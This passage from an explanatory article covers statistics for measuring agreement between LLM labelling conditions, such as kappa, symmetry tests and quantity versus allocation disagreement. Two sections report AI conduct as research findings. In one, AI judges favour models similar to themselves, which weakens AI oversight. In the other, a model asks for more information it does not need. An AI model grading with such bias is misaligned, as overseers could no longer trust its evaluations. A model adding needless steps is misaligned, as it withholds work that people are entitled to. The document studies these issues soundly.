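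Voting raises agreement because a group of prompts is more likely than a single prompt to give the label that most wordings produce. Suppose that 80% of all possible wordings give a question the label "location" and 20% give it "entity". Two randomly chosen wordings agree 68% of the time. A group of five has a majority for "location" 94% of the time, so two independent groups agree 89% of the time. Agreement increases whether or not "location" is correct. If the wordings divide evenly between the two labels, two groups agree only half the time, the same as two single wordings.

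The result for groups of ten may be somewhat too high. Liu does not explain how the groups were formed, but if they were drawn at random from 20 prompts, two groups would share five prompts on average, and their majorities would agree partly because they include some of the same votes.

Liu also warns that voting can reinforce a wrong answer. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, voting over paraphrases changed accuracy by no more than five percentage points compared with asking the original questions, and lowered it more often than it raised it. GPT-4o solved 79.2% of a set of mathematics problems with either method, but the result changed on 9.7% of the problems.

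### Flips in compressed models

The same reasoning applies when two conditions differ in the model rather than the prompt. Developers often compress a model to save memory, for example by storing the numbers it learned in training with 4 or 8 bits each instead of 16. They usually check the compressed copy by comparing its accuracy with the original's. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) proposed also measuring *flips*, the share of answers that change from right to wrong or wrong to right. Across seven tests, six compression schemes changed accuracy by no more than about two percentage points, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. Flips leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, so a full disagreement rate would be higher. Including those changes would raise the count by 43% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

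Accuracy falls less than one would expect, given that a right answer on a four-option question can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer can become right in only one way. Dutta and colleagues explain the near balance between right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes by the *top margin*, the difference between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices. Compression slightly changes these probabilities, and when the margin is small, the two choices can switch order. Wrong answers have smaller margins. On MMLU, Llama2-70b's average margin was 0.43 for wrong answers and 0.76 for right ones. Under one 4-bit scheme, the model changed 13.2% of its wrong answers and 5.0% of its right ones.

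Suppose that this model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. At these rates, 30 of its right answers become wrong and 53 of its wrong answers change. If those 53 changed to one of the other three options at random, about 18 would become right, and accuracy would fall by 1.2 percentage points. But the options are not equally likely. The MMLU figures show 43 changes from one wrong answer to another for every 100 flips between right and wrong. If half of those flips are gains, then 50 of the 93 changed wrong answers, or 54%, became right. At that rate, the model would gain about 29 right answers and lose 30, so its accuracy would barely move even though 83 of its 1,000 answers changed.

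Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should behave like the original, so the distance between them matters even when their accuracy is equal. In a test of open-ended conversation, GPT-4 rated the compressed copies of Llama2-70b between 6.8 and 7.2 out of ten and the original 7.4. For the larger models, copies with more flips tended to get lower ratings. Some compressed copies of smaller models scored higher than the originals, probably because the ratings were noisy. Dutta and colleagues describe flips as only a warning that behaviour has changed, and some flips might have occurred without compression.

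In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) uses "flip" for any change in a model's most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), whether or not the answer is right. In 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, the flip rate was close to the *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' next-token probabilities, with a median ratio of 1.05. If compression shifts an average of 4% of the probability from some tokens to others, about 4% of the model's top choices change. Counting changed decisions therefore also indicates how far the underlying probabilities have moved, although the ratio was lower for two models on computer code.

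### What a plain rate leaves out

A plain rate can be high because nearly all items have the same label. De Vet and colleagues also concede that one overall rate gives too little information, and recommend examining agreement on each label separately. In their first example, the rheumatologists agree that 33 pairs of X-rays show worsening and that five don't, and disagree on eight. When one of them sees worsening, the other agrees 89% of the time, compared with only 56% when one sees none.

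The rate alone also doesn't show which labels changed. In the moderation example, 38 of the 58 changes between A and B move a message from "unclear" to "acceptable". If a human reviews every unclear message, switching from A to B would remove most of those messages from review. Felicio makes a similar point about compression methods, which can change the same number of decisions but do different amounts of harm.

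It also doesn't show whether the changes are spread evenly over the items. When Zhang and colleagues added meaningless text to questions, the 10% of questions whose success rates rose most and the 10% whose rates fell most accounted for 88.3% of the total change.

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that comparing answers misses instability inside the model. They divide a model's score for the correct answer into the effects of combinations of words in the question, and make small changes to the prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In their case studies, even when the model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important effects reversed direction, more than doubled or fell by more than half. These changes don't affect a moderation team as long as the labels stay the same, but they may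 indicate that another rewording would change the labels.

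## The case for correcting agreement for chance

Two prompts can produce the same label for most items even if their labels aren't based on the same content. Suppose a model labels messages independently at random under each prompt, marking 90% acceptable and 10% violating. Both labels will be "acceptable" for about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the messages and "violating" for about 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the prompts will agree on about 82%. Supporters of chance correction conclude that an agreement rate means little unless we know how much agreement the label totals would produce by chance.

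Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe a two-class task in which 95% of the items belong to one class. Two people who labelled at random in those proportions would agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. Chance agreement also depends on the number of labels. Two people who choose evenly at random agree half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. Artstein and Poesio therefore hold that uncorrected agreement rates from different studies can't be compared.

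*Measurement in Health and Disease* describes a panel that reviewed whether a group of caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of members agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of the operations. If each member called 80% of the operations appropriate, chance alone would produce 68% agreement, which is more than some pairs achieved. Readers can't tell whether the members agreed more than chance would predict without knowing how often each one said "appropriate".

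Two prompts can agree often even when one gives the same answer to every message. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* (Bland, 2015) describes an observer who answers "No" to every case and still agrees with a colleague 80% of the time. In the moderation example, a faulty prompt that always gave the answer "acceptable" would agree with prompt A on 900 of the 1,000 messages. Its 10% disagreement rate would not look alarming beside the 8.1% between B and C, whose answers do depend on the messages.

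### Cohen's kappa

To calculate Cohen's kappa, write p_o for the observed agreement, a_i for the share of items that get label i under the first condition and b_i for the share under the second. Unrelated conditions would both give label i to a share a_i × b_i of the items, so the expected agreement is

p_e = a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + … + a_K b_K

For prompts A and B this is 0.04 × 0.035 + 0.06 × 0.03 + 0.90 × 0.935 = 0.845. Agreement can't exceed 1, which leaves 1 − p_e as the most that two conditions can achieve beyond chance. They actually achieve p_o − p_e. Kappa is the ratio of the two:

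kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

It is 1 for identical labels, 0 when the conditions agree only as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. The always-"acceptable" prompt gets exactly 0 against A, since its observed and expected agreement are both 90%. The comparisons in the moderation example come out as follows:

| Comparison | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
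|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 94.2% | 84.5% | 0.63 |
| A and C | 93.4% | 81.5% | 0.64 |
| B and C | 91.9% | 84.5% | 0.48 |
| A and A again | 97.6% | 81.5% | 0.87 |

Kappa can also be written as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, which is often easier to picture. If their labels were unrelated, A and B would disagree on about 155 messages. They disagree on 58, or 37% of 155, so kappa is 0.63.

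Correcting for chance reverses the order of two pairs here. Prompt A agrees with B on more messages (94.2%) than with C, but its kappa with C is marginally higher. B calls more messages acceptable than C does, so A and B would agree more often by chance, which lowers their kappa.

Researchers often describe kappa values using a 1977 scale that calls 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Bland reproduces this scale but warns that it is only a guide. On this scale, A and B agree substantially, although B agreed with A on only 20 of the 60 messages that A called unclear.

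Chance agreement is also a questionable zero point for the scale, because two prompts that put the same question to the same model will almost never produce unrelated labels. Showing that they beat chance therefore proves very little. A team that wants to know whether the wording matters learns more by comparing the 0.63 between prompts A and B with the 0.87 between two runs of A. Kappa does help detect a prompt whose labels no longer depend on the content, but it can behave oddly when one label dominates.

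### One score for many conditions

A study with 20 prompts has 190 pairwise kappas, but researchers usually want a single figure, such as Fleiss' kappa. Its observed agreement is the mean pairwise agreement rate that Liu reports. Its expected agreement is the sum of the squared label shares after pooling the labels from all conditions. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa generalises Scott's pi, an older coefficient that also pools the labels, rather than Cohen's kappa, which uses each condition's own label shares.

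Prompts A, B and C agree on 93.2% of the messages on average. Together they use "violating" for 3.8% of their labels, "unclear" for 5% and "acceptable" for 91.2%, which gives an expected agreement of 83.5%. Fleiss' kappa is therefore (0.932 − 0.835) / (1 − 0.835) = 0.59.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected from the pooled labels, with a small correction for sample size. For the three prompts, alpha is also 0.59. Its advantage is that it works when some labels are missing and can give partial credit for close grades.

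Average agreement and Fleiss' kappa can each show that a set of prompts is unreliable, but finding the prompt responsible takes the matrix. The three prompts would have the same average agreement if every pair disagreed on about 6.8% of the messages, or if A and C disagreed on only 0.5% and B disagreed with each of them on 10%. With the same pooled labels, Fleiss' kappa would be 0.59 in both cases. A team could fix the second problem by rewriting prompt B, but would have no obvious prompt to rewrite in the first.

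### Kappa as a copying rate

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to interpret kappa in terms of items. In its model, one classifier copies another's label with probability c and otherwise draws a label at random, using each label as often as the other classifier does. The two classifiers then have equal marginals, and kappa equals c. A kappa of 0.64 therefore corresponds to copying the label on 64% of items, on average, and drawing the rest at random.

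The proof needs only the two ways in which the labels can match. Either the second classifier copies, which makes a match certain, or it draws at random and matches by luck with probability p_e. The observed agreement is therefore

p_o = c + (1 − c) × p_e

Subtracting p_e from both sides leaves p_o − p_e = c × (1 − p_e). Dividing by 1 − p_e gives kappa on the left and c on the right.

Prompts A and C have equal marginals, so the result applies to them. C agrees with A as often as if its labels had been copied from A on 643 messages and assigned at random on the other 357. About 291 of the random labels would match by chance, which together with the 643 copied labels gives the 934 matches in the cross-table.

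This describes how often C matches A, not how C chooses its labels. If C copied some of A's labels and guessed the rest at random, its 66 mismatches would include about 26 between "violating" and "acceptable" and fewer than two between "violating" and "unclear", because random guesses rarely pick a rare label. The cross-table has 12 of each. C confuses neighbouring labels in a way random guessing would not produce.

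When the marginals differ, the copier's guesses follow label shares of their own. The same steps then lead to

kappa = c × f, where f = (1 − sum of a_i²) / (1 − sum of a_i b_i)

Here a_i are the label shares of the condition being copied, and b_i are those of the copier, including the labels it copied. The factor f would be 0.80 and the copying rate 0.79 if prompt A copied B, but 1.19 and 0.53 if B copied A. The second case is impossible under the model, because copying 53% of A's labels would give B about 32 "unclear" labels, and B has only 30. The kappa of 0.63 between A and B therefore doesn't correspond to any single copying rate.

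The factor f equals 1 whenever the copied condition uses all labels equally often, whatever the copier does. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing test items so that this happens. For the moderation team, that would mean a test set in which prompt A gives each label to a third of the messages. The copying rate would then be easy to read, but it would describe a mix of messages very unlike the one the team receives.

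### How precise is a kappa?

A few items can change kappa noticeably, so it should be reported with a confidence interval. Klein and colleagues use the *bootstrap*, which draws N items at random with replacement from the original N, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each item keeps its pair of labels, and kappa is recalculated on the new sample. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the kappa values form the interval.

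Klein and colleagues studied whether two classifiers get the same items right. In their simulations with a true value of 0.5, the interval still spanned about 0.2 at 400 trials, where a trial is one item labelled by both classifiers. They recommend at least 1,000 trials. The intervals were widest when accuracy was close to 0% or 100%, where small samples also gave values that were too low on average.

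They then recalculated a well-known comparison of 52 image-recognition models with human observers. People still agreed more with one another than the models agreed with people. But each model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so the data did not establish their order.

Versions of the formula for the interval also differ. The one in Bland's textbook treats the expected agreement as a known number, although it is calculated from the same labels as the observed agreement. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) cites this textbook among influential works that still use the formula after statisticians had shown it to be wrong. The error makes little difference for prompts A and B, where the textbook formula gives a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.72 and the corrected formula, from 1969, gives 0.54 to 0.71.

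With the corrected formula, the interval for A and C runs from 0.57 to 0.72, and the interval for A and its rerun from 0.82 to 0.92. The data can't show whether A is closer to B or to C, but they show that changing the prompt matters more than running it again. For a close comparison between two pairs, bootstrapping the difference is better. For each bootstrap sample of messages, the program calculates both kappas and records the difference between them. This accounts for both kappas depending on the same messages and the same labels from prompt A.

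### Prompt stability scoring

*Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* uses alpha to separate the effect of rerunning a prompt from that of rewording it. The researchers had GPT-3.5 label six political datasets: tweets by US senators, British party manifestos, New York Times articles, tweets about Donald Trump, survey answers about the most important issue facing Britain, and profiles of American voters. Each dataset had two versions of the task, usually an easier and a harder one, and the twelve tasks produced about 3.1 million labels.

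To measure stability within a prompt, the researchers ran it 30 times on up to 500 items at a temperature of 0.1 and treated each run as a rater. To measure stability across prompts, they used a separate program, PEGASUS, to paraphrase the original prompt and treated each paraphrase as a rater. At low values of PEGASUS's own temperature setting, the paraphrases stay close to the original wording. At high values they drift and eventually become garbled. The researchers generated ten paraphrases at each of 25 settings from 0.1 to 5 and calculated one alpha per setting. They treated 0.8 as roughly good agreement, following a convention for human coders.

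Results on most tasks were stable when the same prompt ran again. The least stable task was guessing whether a person had voted for Biden or Trump from a profile that left out the person's party and ideology. Rewording the prompt reduced consistency more than rerunning it. On seven of the twelve tasks, alpha quickly fell below 0.8 or swung widely while the paraphrases were still fairly close to the original. These included both tasks on newspaper articles, both on attitudes to Trump and both on the survey answers.

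In the survey tasks, the model often replied in the wrong format, and once the researchers removed these replies, alpha became high and steady. Removing such replies from the voter task changed little, which suggests that the profiles held too little information for a stable guess. The newer GPT-4o mini was more stable than GPT-3.5 on some of the hardest tasks, but about equally unstable on the voter task.

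Such a check can be inexpensive. The full set of experiments cost about $158 with GPT-3.5, and a random 2% of the data, about $3 worth, was enough to recover the main trends for most datasets.

The published bootstrap probably makes the scores somewhat too high. It draws individual labels with replacement, so the same label can appear twice for one item and count as two raters who agree. On average, this would halve the measured disagreement with two runs and lower it by about a tenth with ten paraphrases. The reported score is the average over these samples, so the bias affects the score as well as its interval. Drawing whole items, as Klein and colleagues do, avoids the problem.

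### Agreement on labels and agreement on errors

Two conditions may agree beyond chance simply because both are good at the task. Anyone who wants to know whether they share weaknesses has to remove the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Geirhos and colleagues introduced *error consistency* for this purpose. It applies kappa to a table that records only whether each answer was right or wrong. If two classifiers have accuracies p_1 and p_2 and make unrelated errors, both will be right or both wrong on a share

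c_exp = p_1 p_2 + (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)

of the items. This takes the place of the expected agreement in the formula for kappa.

The 100 messages from the toxicity example show how different the two scores can be. Wordings A and B each made ten errors, four of them on the same messages, and gave the same label to 88 messages. Kappa for the labels is 0.61. Because there are only two labels, two wrong answers always match, so A and B were also both right or both wrong on those 88 messages. But two classifiers with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors would be expected to do the same on 82, so error consistency is only (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. Most of the agreement on labels comes from both wordings being right most of the time.

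Geirhos and colleagues used the measure to compare neural networks with people. In one test, the pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.331. ResNet-50, a standard network, scored 0.068 against people, and CORnet-S, which its designers had modelled on the brain, scored 0.066. The two networks scored 0.711 against each other. CORnet-S therefore tended to make mistakes on the same pictures as a standard network, while its mistakes overlapped with people's hardly more than chance would predict.

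Error consistency requires correct labels, which comparing prompts doesn't otherwise need. It also fails when one condition gets every item right. The score is then 0 however well the other condition does, because the two share no errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out two further weaknesses. On a multiple-choice question, error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. It also ignores how sure the models are, so a model that gives an option 51% counts the same as one that gives it 99%. Their own measure, CAPA, keeps the form of kappa:

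CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to the same option and add up the products over all options. The average over all questions is c_obs, the chance that the models would match if each drew its answer according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement is

c_exp = q_1 q_2 + (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2) × r

where q_1 and q_2 are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The factor r is the average of 1 / (K − 1) over the questions, K being the number of options. It is the chance that two models that both choose a wrong option choose the same one, if they pick evenly among the wrong options. Goel and colleagues can't use marginals here, because "B" means something different in every question.

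Suppose two models each give the correct option 70% of the time on average and every question has four options. Then c_exp is 0.49 + 0.09 / 3 = 0.52. If c_obs is 0.70, CAPA is 0.18 / 0.48 = 0.375. A model compared with itself scores below 1 unless it is always certain, because two draws from the same probabilities can differ. So some of the difference CAPA measures between models is the same randomness that a rerun baseline measures.

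Goel and colleagues mainly studied how language models grade one another. Nine models judged other models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between score and CAPA averaged 0.84. Better models also tend to resemble good judges, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after correcting for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

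In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even after the adjustment for accuracy. These results suggest that when two capable models agree on a label, the second adds less evidence than its accuracy would imply. The results are correlations, so they don't prove that similarity causes a judge to be lenient. The models also all date from early 2025 or before.

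## The case for reading the cells of the table

Supporters of a third approach object that a single score, whether a plain rate or kappa, leaves out what they consider the main finding: which labels change between conditions, and in which direction. In the moderation example, kappa is 0.63 for prompts A and B and 0.64 for A and C, so the two pairs look about equally inconsistent. But 38 messages go from "unclear" under A to "acceptable" under B and only five go the other way, while between A and C, 21 messages move in each direction. Replacing A with B would halve the number of unclear messages, from 60 to 30, whereas replacing it with C would leave the number at 60, although 27 of them would be different messages.

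Machado, Ruiz and Abraham (2019), in *A New Statistical Approach for Comparing Algorithms for Lexicon Based Sentiment Analysis*, had two simple programs label 2,233 Portuguese book reviews as positive, negative or neutral. One program looked up all words in a dictionary of emotional terms, and the other looked up only adjectives. With one dictionary, agreement was low, with a kappa of just 0.17, but the table shows that most of the disagreements were of one kind. Of the 1,219 disagreements, 1,009 were reviews that the first program called positive and the second neutral. Only 24 were the reverse, and in only 53 did one program say positive and the other negative. The second program probably missed praise that contained no listed adjectives, which is a much easier problem to fix than a general lack of agreement.

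### Why reruns give a symmetric table

The direction of disagreements matters because random variation doesn't favor one direction over the other. Suppose a model gives item x the label i with probability p_i(x), and two runs of the same prompt are independent. The chance of getting i in the first run and j in the second is p_i(x) × p_j(x), which is also the chance of getting j first and i second. Summed over all items, these probabilities give n_ij and n_ji the same expected value. The table comparing the two runs is therefore symmetric on average, and any imbalance in it is due to chance.

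If two prompts had the same effect, each item that changed label between them would be equally likely to move in either direction, like a fair coin toss. Between prompts A and B, 43 messages switch between "unclear" and "acceptable", and 38 of them switch in the same direction. A fair coin tossed 43 times gives a split at least that uneven about once in four million attempts. The imbalance must therefore come from a difference between the prompts, provided that nothing else changed between the runs, such as the provider's version of the model. However, two prompts can differ systematically and still produce a symmetric table.

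### McNemar's test

McNemar's test applies this reasoning to two labels. It ignores the items on the diagonal and compares the two kinds of change:

(n_12 − n_21)² / (n_12 + n_21)

If changes in both directions are equally likely, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. In the toxicity example, nine messages changed from toxic under wording A to harmless under B, and three changed the other way. The statistic is 36 / 12 = 3, and an imbalance this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. With so few changes, it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probability directly, which gives 15%, so the imbalance could easily be luck. With ten times as many messages and the same proportions, 90 against 30, the statistic would be 30, and an imbalance that large would very rarely occur by chance.

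The same test can compare accuracy if correct labels are available. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) uses it to test whether one prompt is right more often than another on the same answers. The two cells then count the items that only the first prompt got right and those that only the second got right. For wordings A and B, each cell holds six messages, so the statistic is 0. Two prompts can be equally accurate and still differ in how often they produce each label, so a researcher who reads "McNemar's test was not significant" needs to know which table was tested.

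### Three or more labels

With more than two labels, Bowker's test calculates McNemar's statistic for every pair of labels and adds up the results. For prompts A and B:

| Labels exchanged | From the first to the second | From the second to the first | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating, unclear | 5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Violating, acceptable | 5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Unclear, acceptable | 38 | 5 | 25.3 |

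The total is 27.1, which researchers compare with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom for each pair of labels, or K(K − 1)/2, which is 3 here. If the true exchanges were symmetric, a total at least this high would occur about six times in a million. Almost all of the total comes from one pair of labels, so the test also shows which pair to examine. For A and C, every exchange is balanced and the total is 0.

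The Stuart-Maxwell test asks a narrower question, whether the two conditions use each label equally often. It starts with the differences between the row and column totals, which for A and B are 5 for "violating", 30 for "unclear" and −35 for "acceptable". It then weighs these differences against the variation that the exchanges would produce by chance. With three labels, if N_ij is the number of items exchanged between i and j in both directions and d_i is the difference for label i, the general formula simplifies to

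(N_23 d_1² + N_13 d_2² + N_12 d_3²) / (N_12 N_13 + N_12 N_23 + N_13 N_23)

For A and B this is 16,850 / 701 = 24.0, and for A and C it is again 0. There are two degrees of freedom rather than three because any two of the differences determine the third.

With two labels, both tests reduce to McNemar's, because unequal exchanges always produce unequal totals. With three labels, they can give opposite results. Suppose that 20 messages move from "violating" to "unclear", 20 from "unclear" to "acceptable" and 20 from "acceptable" to "violating", with none moving back. Every label keeps its total, so Stuart-Maxwell gives 0, while Bowker gives 60. A non-significant Stuart-Maxwell result therefore doesn't show that the messages kept their labels. *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025) used Stuart-Maxwell to compare a language model's labels for original tweets and for a normalised version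 of them. The result, 15.3 with 16 degrees of freedom (p = 0.50), gives no sign that the model used any label more often for one version than for the other, but it doesn't show how many tweets changed label.

Neither test measures how lopsided a table is, because both statistics grow with the number of items. *Visualization for departures from symmetry with the power-divergence-type measure* (Urasaki, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2024) uses a family of measures that run from 0, for perfect symmetry, to 1, when the disagreements between any two categories all go in the same direction. One of them is Bowker's statistic divided by the number of disagreements, which for A and B is 27.1 / 58 = 0.47.

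A survey in *symmetry*, a page in the manual for the statistical software Stata, shows why this is useful. In October 1986, and again in January 1987 after the Iran-Contra scandal, 344 Americans gave their opinion of President Reagan's handling of foreign affairs. Fifty-six people went from agreeing to disagreeing and 28 went the other way. Bowker's statistic is 14.9 (p = 0.002), so opinion almost certainly shifted. But 226 people changed their answer, and most of the changes cancelled out, so the asymmetry is only 0.07.

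### Quantity and allocation

Pontius and Millones proposed in 2011 to divide disagreement into two parts, which a reader can understand without any test. *Quantity disagreement* is the part that comes from the conditions using labels in different amounts. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the row and column totals, as a share of all items:

quantity = (|d_1| + |d_2| + … + |d_K|) / 2N

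*Allocation disagreement* is the rest of the disagreement, which comes from giving the same label to different items. For A and B, quantity disagreement is (5 + 30 + 35) / 2,000 = 3.5%, so allocation disagreement accounts for the remaining 2.3 of the 5.8 percentage points.

| Comparison | Disagreement | Quantity | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5.8% | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| A and C | 6.6% | 0 | 6.6 |
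| B and C | 8.1% | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| A and A again | 2.4% | 0 | 2.4 |

Separating quantity from allocation helps because different users care about different parts. A researcher who only wants to know what share of messages is unclear would get the same answer from A or C, even though A and C disagree more than A and B. Allocation matters just as much as quantity to someone whose message one prompt would remove and the other would keep.

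Two runs of the same prompt rarely produce exactly equal totals, so some quantity disagreement arises by chance. The Stuart-Maxwell test is needed to judge whether there is more than that. Allocation disagreement can be systematic rather than random. In the example where 60 messages move in a circle, all of the disagreement is allocation, although every exchange between categories goes one way.

### Three models that decide, ask or defer

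Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, applied these tests to language models that diagnose patients from incomplete records. They took 50 synthetic cases and showed each one with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of its evidence, which made 200 items. Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra each chose whether to make a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of information or defer to a clinician. The conditions here are models rather than prompts, but the tables work in the same way. The split into quantity and allocation follows from the rates at which each model chose each action:

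| Models | Disagreement | Quantity | Allocation | Stuart-Maxwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Gemini | 50.5% | 46.5 | 4.0 | 93.2 |
| Qwen and GPT | 61.5% | 44.0 | 17.5 | 89.0 |
| Gemini and GPT | 33.5% | 24.0 | 9.5 | 46.6 |

Most of the disagreement is about quantity, meaning how often each model takes each action. Qwen asked for more information 65% of the time and made a diagnosis only 18.5% of the time. Gemini made a diagnosis 65% of the time and almost never deferred, while GPT deferred on a quarter of the items. The models differ mainly in how readily they commit to a diagnosis. Qwen asked for more information even in half of the cases where it already had all the evidence, though the prompt didn't indicate that there was no more to get. The table can't show which model was right to ask or defer, because the dataset includes correct diagnoses but not correct actions.

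All three Stuart-Maxwell results are highly significant, but the test assumes that items are independent, and each patient appears four times. In the worst case, the four versions of a patient would provide no more information than one, and the statistics would be about a quarter as large. The smallest would then be 11.6, and the probability of getting a value at least that large by chance is only 0.3%. Yang and Wu also ran nine McNemar tests, comparing each action with the other two for each pair of models. The weakest result, that GPT deferred more often than Qwen (p = 0.04), would not be significant after this adjustment. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) also uses repeated evaluations of the same headlines, and treats its tests between pairs of models as exploratory for that reason.

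Yang and Wu also turned off GPT's reasoning but left this setting unspecified for the other two models, so some of the differences may come from the settings.

### Which cells stand out

A cell can be large just because one condition uses a label often. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, where 20 language models assigned 1,000 short Russian texts to ten human values, such as tradition, security and pleasure. The researchers compared the models' labels with reference labels, but the same method works for comparing two prompts. They shuffled each model's wrong answers 10,000 times, keeping fixed the number of errors for each correct value and the number of times the model wrongly chose each value. A cell stands out if its count is higher than in nearly all of the shuffled tables. Models labelled tradition as conformity about 4.5 times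 as often as expected from the shuffling.

Reading individual cells becomes useful with longer lists of labels, but it adds little when there are only three. For prompts A and B, the totals of the off-diagonal cells already limit the cell with 38 messages to between 35 and 40.

Chetvergov and colleagues also distinguish confusions that go both ways from those that go one way. The models labelled 29.5% of the texts about universalism (concern for all people) as benevolence (concern for those close to you), but made the opposite error on only 2.9%. Stimulation and hedonism looked like a two-way confusion, at 18.2% and 14.5%, but those figures pool all the models. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism. Strong one-way errors in opposite directions can therefore look balanced in a pooled table. Adding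 up the cross-tables of many prompt pairs before checking their direction can hide one-way errors in the same way.

### Testing 190 pairs

Twenty prompts, as in Liu's study, make 190 cross-tables. If the prompts were interchangeable and a researcher tested every pair at the 5% level, about 9.5 pairs would look significant by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a pair needs a p-value below 0.05 / 190 = 0.00026. Holm's method uses that threshold for the smallest p-value, 0.05 / 189 for the next, and so on until one fails, which gives the same protection against false positives and finds at least as many differences.

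Both methods limit the chance of even one false alarm. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results reported as significant. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is no more than k × 0.05 / 190, and reports the k smallest as significant. *Lost in Translation* (2026) uses it on 70 combinations of model and language to test whether translating a test changes a model's bias score. The paper also checks that its procedure can detect a real change, by adding shifts of known size to scores that should not differ and repeating the analysis 200 times for each size. A team comparing prompts could run a similar check by switching a known number of labels in a rerun.

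Reading the cells is particularly important when a table has few samples. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) uses the Stuart-Maxwell test with the Benjamini-Hochberg method to check whether demographic labels shift after models exchange material. One of its categories has only nine samples and a p-value of 1.0, which is very weak evidence that nothing changed.

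The 190 tests are also not independent, because every prompt takes part in 19 of them. If one prompt overuses a label and the other 19 behave alike, up to 19 pairs may be significant because of that one prompt. Some differences in label totals also follow from others. A uses "unclear" 30 more times than B and exactly as often as C, so C must use it 30 more times than B. For each label, the 19 differences between one prompt and each of the others determine all 190.

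Bonferroni and Holm remain valid when tests are related, although they may be stricter than necessary. Another option is to start with a single test of all the conditions. PSI AIMS's *Marginal Homogeneity Tests* describes a function for the statistics program R that covers McNemar and Stuart-Maxwell and, for more than two conditions, Cochran's Q and Madansky's test of interchangeability.

Shuffling is a more flexible solution. *PowerBench* (2026) measures how a model's refusals vary across eight languages by subtracting the lowest refusal rate from the highest. This difference is above zero even without any bias, since some language always comes out highest. To find how large it would be by chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffle each request's eight verdicts among the languages and recalculate the difference.

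For 20 prompts, one would shuffle each item's 20 labels among the prompts and record the largest of the 190 Bowker statistics. After a few thousand repetitions, the threshold for every pair is the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed. Because each shuffle produces all 190 tables from the same labels, the threshold accounts for their overlap.

### "No" or "not documented"

Murin's study used hospital notes from MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records from one American hospital. With the smaller GPT-5.4 model, there were 24,523 disagreements over the form's 17 yes/no questions. Only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no", while 29.4% were between "yes" and "not documented" and 68.6% between "no" and "not documented". The cells show that the prompts rarely led to opposite claims about a patient and mostly differed over whether a note denied a problem or just didn't mention it.

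Murin concludes that the form causes much of the disagreement because it requires a distinction that the model doesn't draw consistently. He points out that most of the disagreements disappear when he merges "no" with "not documented". But merging two labels always removes the disagreements between them, so this result adds no evidence beyond the first finding. The comparison with other mergers is stronger evidence, since merging "yes" with "no" would have removed only 1.9% of the disagreements. However, "no" may be a more common answer than "yes", which would give the model more chances to confuse it with "not documented". A shuffling test like that of Chetvergov and colleagues could check this.

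Merging labels doesn't always raise kappa, because it also raises the agreement expected by chance. In the moderation example, merging "unclear" with "acceptable" reduces the disagreements between A and B from 58 to 15 and raises kappa from 0.63 to 0.79. Merging "violating" with "acceptable" also reduces the disagreements, to 50, but lowers kappa to 0.42. An increase in kappa is therefore somewhat better evidence than a drop in disagreements that the prompts confused the merged labels. Murin found an increase for most flags. On 1,500 notes, excluding one flag with too few "yes" answers, the median kappa between prompts rose from 0.69 to 0.81 for the smaller model and from 0.68 to 0.91 for the larger one.

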